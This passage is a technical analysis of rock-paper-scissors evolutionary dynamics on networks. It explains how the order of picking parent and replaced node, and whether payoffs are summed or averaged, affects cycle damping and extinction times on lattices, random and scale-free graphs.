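Even on a line of three nodes, it matters a lot whether the simulation first picks the parent or the node to be replaced. If it picks the parent first, it picks an end node two times out of three. An end node can only replace the middle node, so the middle node is replaced in two thirds of the steps. If the simulation picks the node to be replaced first, it again picks an end node two times out of three, but now the middle node supplies the new strategy. Maciejewski and colleagues use this example to show that the best-connected position can be the worst or the best to occupy, even when payoffs have no effect.

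The general result comes from research on the voter model, in which nodes copy neighbours regardless of payoffs. *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* compares three update orders. In the table, m is the mean degree, and the last column gives the relative chance that a strategy that starts at a single node eventually takes over.

| Order | Times per sweep that a node of degree k may be replaced | Times per sweep that it is the parent | Chance of taking over |
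|---|---|---|---|
| Parent first | k/m | 1 | proportional to 1/k |
| Random link, then a random direction | k/m | k/m | the same for every node |
| Node to be replaced first | 1 | k/m | proportional to k |

The three orders are equivalent when all nodes have the same degree, but they differ greatly on a star. If only the hub holds a given strategy, that strategy takes over with probability 1/2 when the node to be replaced is chosen first. When the parent is chosen first, the probability is only about 1/N², or one in 10,000 for a star with 100 leaves.

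Antal, Redner and Sood, in *Evolutionary dynamics on degree-heterogeneous graphs*, find the same dependence on degree when the new strategy has a small, constant advantage. They explain that when nodes look for a neighbour to copy, many neighbours copy a hub before it next copies one of them, but when parents impose their strategies, some neighbour usually overwrites the hub's strategy before the hub can spread it. *Dynamics of Voter Models on Simple and Complex Networks* (2017) describes hubs as effectively controlling their many low-degree neighbours when nodes look for a neighbour to copy.

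*Voter Model on Heterogeneous Graphs* shows mathematically that hubs with this much influence also speed up random drift. A Barabási-Albert network of 1,000 nodes with a mean degree of 4 drifts like a well-mixed population of about 360 when the node to be replaced is chosen first, and like one of nearly 1,500 when the parent is chosen first. Drift is therefore about four times as fast in the first case.

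### Equal speeds remove the damping

Faster drift shortens survival, but the extinction time would still grow exponentially if unequal speeds continued to damp the cycle. The order of picking also removes this damping.

Schütt and Claussen give no degree-class equations for the third rule, but they are easy to write down for averaged payoffs. As before, x_k, y_k and z_k are the shares of rock, paper and scissors among nodes of degree k, and X, Y and Z are the shares among random neighbours. The expected payoffs are π_R = Z − Y for rock, π_P = X − Z for paper and π_S = Y − X for scissors, whatever the degree. Write [u] for u if it is positive and for zero otherwise. With time in sweeps,

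dx_k/dt = ½ (X y_k [π_R − π_P] + X z_k [π_R − π_S] − x_k Y [π_P − π_R] − x_k Z [π_S − π_R]).

The first two terms represent paper and scissors nodes that copy rock, and the last two represent rock nodes that copy paper or scissors. The degree k appears only as a label, because each node gets one chance to change per sweep, however many neighbours it has.

If all degree classes start with the same shares, they keep the same shares forever, and the equation becomes

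dx/dt = x(z − y)/2.

This is the well-mixed equation at half speed, with the same neutral loops. For example, if 40% of the nodes in every class play rock, 35% paper and 25% scissors, rock's expected payoff is −0.10. Its share then falls by 2 percentage points per sweep among both nodes of degree 4 and nodes of degree 100. Because the classes change at the same rate, no lag develops between them to damp the cycle.

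To find out which of the two changes matters, one can make them separately. Suppose the simulation picks the node to be replaced first but otherwise follows the local update rule. Near equilibrium, the equation is then

dx_k/dt = (X − x_k)/2 + (w/6)(Z − Y).

When the parent is chosen first, the right-hand side is multiplied by k/m and the population average replaces X in the first term. Without that factor, every class moves towards the same value at the same speed. The differences between classes then die out and leave a neutral cycle, so changing the order is enough to remove the damping.

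Now suppose the simulation still picks the parent first, but nodes copy only better-off neighbours. Near equilibrium,

dx_k/dt = (k/m)(Z − Y)/6.

Classes with a higher degree swing more widely, but all classes peak at the same time. The same happens in Masuda's model of fast and slow players when players copy only those who are doing better. The table summarises the four combinations.

| | Parent first | Node to be replaced first |
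|---|---|---|
| Nodes sometimes copy worse-off neighbours | hubs run ahead, cycle damped | equal speeds, neutral cycle |
| Nodes copy only better-off neighbours | wider swings at hubs but no lag, neutral cycle | equal speeds, neutral cycle |

In this approximation, either change alone would remove the damping.

### Local differences in payoff

The mean-field approximation gives all players of one strategy the same payoff. In a real network, the averaged payoff of a node with only four neighbours has a standard deviation of about 0.4. Even when the three strategies earn the same on average, many nodes therefore have a neighbour that is better off by chance, and they sometimes copy it. The mean-field equations lack this copying near equilibrium.

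This changes the result for the combination in which the parent comes first and nodes copy only better-off neighbours. In a network with equal numbers of nodes of degree 4 and degree 8, a node copies a neighbour with a different strategy in about 12% of attempts if the three strategies are equally common and neighbours are random. Adding copying at this rate to the equations makes the hubs run ahead again. A disturbance then shrinks to about 0.65 of its size per cycle, close to the 0.68 under the local update rule with w = 0.5. Refusing to copy worse-off neighbours would therefore not remove the damping by itself.

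Chance differences in payoff don't restore the damping when the node to be replaced is chosen first. They make copying more frequent, but equally so in both directions, so each class still follows the average payoffs at nearly the same speed. A small difference remains because the two nodes being compared also play each other. A win against one neighbour adds 1/k to the averaged payoff of a node with k neighbours, so it counts for more when k is small. By a rough estimate, this makes degree-4 nodes cycle about 5% faster than degree-8 nodes. When the parent is chosen first, degree-4 nodes cycle only half as fast as degree-8 nodes.

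The order of picking is therefore the most likely reason why unequal degrees no longer help. Guo and colleagues' simulations of random death support this explanation because they involve no payoffs. Every site was also equally likely to be replaced in those simulations, and all three species survived on the lattice but not on the random and scale-free networks. Schütt and Claussen did not vary the order on its own. A direct test would require running the local update rule on a Barabási-Albert network with the order reversed, and the third rule with the parent picked first.

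The calculation also fails to explain why simulated extinction times grow more slowly than N² even on random regular graphs. It predicts neutral cycles, with extinction times proportional to N² apart from the slowly changing effect of hubs on random drift. Random regular graphs have no hubs, and the order of picking makes no difference on them, so something else must push the population towards losing a strategy. The approximation leaves out this effect because it ignores the similarity between neighbours.

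### Why only the lattice keeps all three strategies

The third rule is closer to fixed invasion rates than its definition suggests. Suppose a scissors node of degree 4 compares payoffs with a rock neighbour of the same degree, and both nodes' other neighbours are random. The link between them adds 1/4 to the rock node's payoff and subtracts 1/4 from the scissors node's, so the rock node is usually better off. Averaging over all possible neighbours gives the following probabilities that one node copies the other.

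| | The loser copies the winner | The winner copies the loser |
|---|---|---|
| Better-off neighbours only, averaged payoffs | 27% | 2% |
| Local update, w = 0.5 | 56% | 44% |

Under the third rule, more than nine in ten of these changes go the way they would if predators always replaced their prey. With eight neighbours each, the figures are about 15% and 3%, so the resemblance is weaker but still clear. Under the local update rule, a large share of the changes go the opposite way.

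With fixed invasion rates, too, all three strategies survive on a large square lattice. On random regular graphs, they survive only in large populations when the degree is 4, and not at all when it is 6. The third rule gives the same pattern on networks with equal degrees, with exponential growth on the lattice and early extinction on random regular graphs.

The comparison also implies that the extinction time on a random regular graph of degree 4 might start to grow exponentially in much larger populations, as it seems to do under fixed invasion rates. Schütt and Claussen's networks are too small to test this.

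Masuda and Konno's rule also lets predators replace their prey, but under it well-connected nodes change more often, which stabilises coexistence. In Szolnoki and Perc's model, fixed differences between sites also stabilise coexistence, even if all nodes have the same degree. The third rule has neither kind of difference, because every node gets one chance to change per sweep.

### Why summed payoffs lengthen survival

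Schütt and Claussen explain the effect of a by comparing the probabilities of copying at a = 1 and a = 0. They conclude that with summed payoffs, low-payoff strategies are more likely to spread and less likely to be replaced by better ones.

A simpler reason could be that less copying takes place with summed payoffs. Consider a hub of degree 100 and a neighbour of degree 4. Their summed payoffs typically differ by about 8.3, and the rule divides this difference by 200 to get the probability of copying. Their averaged payoffs typically differ by about 0.42, which the rule divides by 2. Copying is therefore about a fifth as likely with summed payoffs. In general, summing instead of averaging multiplies the probability by √(k_min/k_max), where k_min and k_max are the smaller and larger of the two degrees.

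On a large scale-free network, this would make copying roughly 30% less frequent. Every process that leads to extinction would therefore slow down, and the extinction time in update steps would rise by about 40% without any change in stability. Summing hardly affects how fast nodes of different degrees cycle relative to one another. In the network with degrees 4 and 8, the degree-8 nodes would cycle about 4% faster than the degree-4 nodes, which is too little to cause much damping.

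The simulations fit this explanation in that the parameter a had less influence on the control network, which has the same degrees as the Barabási-Albert network but otherwise random wiring. As a Barabási-Albert network grows, new nodes with few links attach mainly to old hubs, so more links join nodes of very different degree, and summing slows copying most on these links. Counting actual rather than attempted strategy changes before extinction would show whether summed payoffs protect coexistence or only delay its end.
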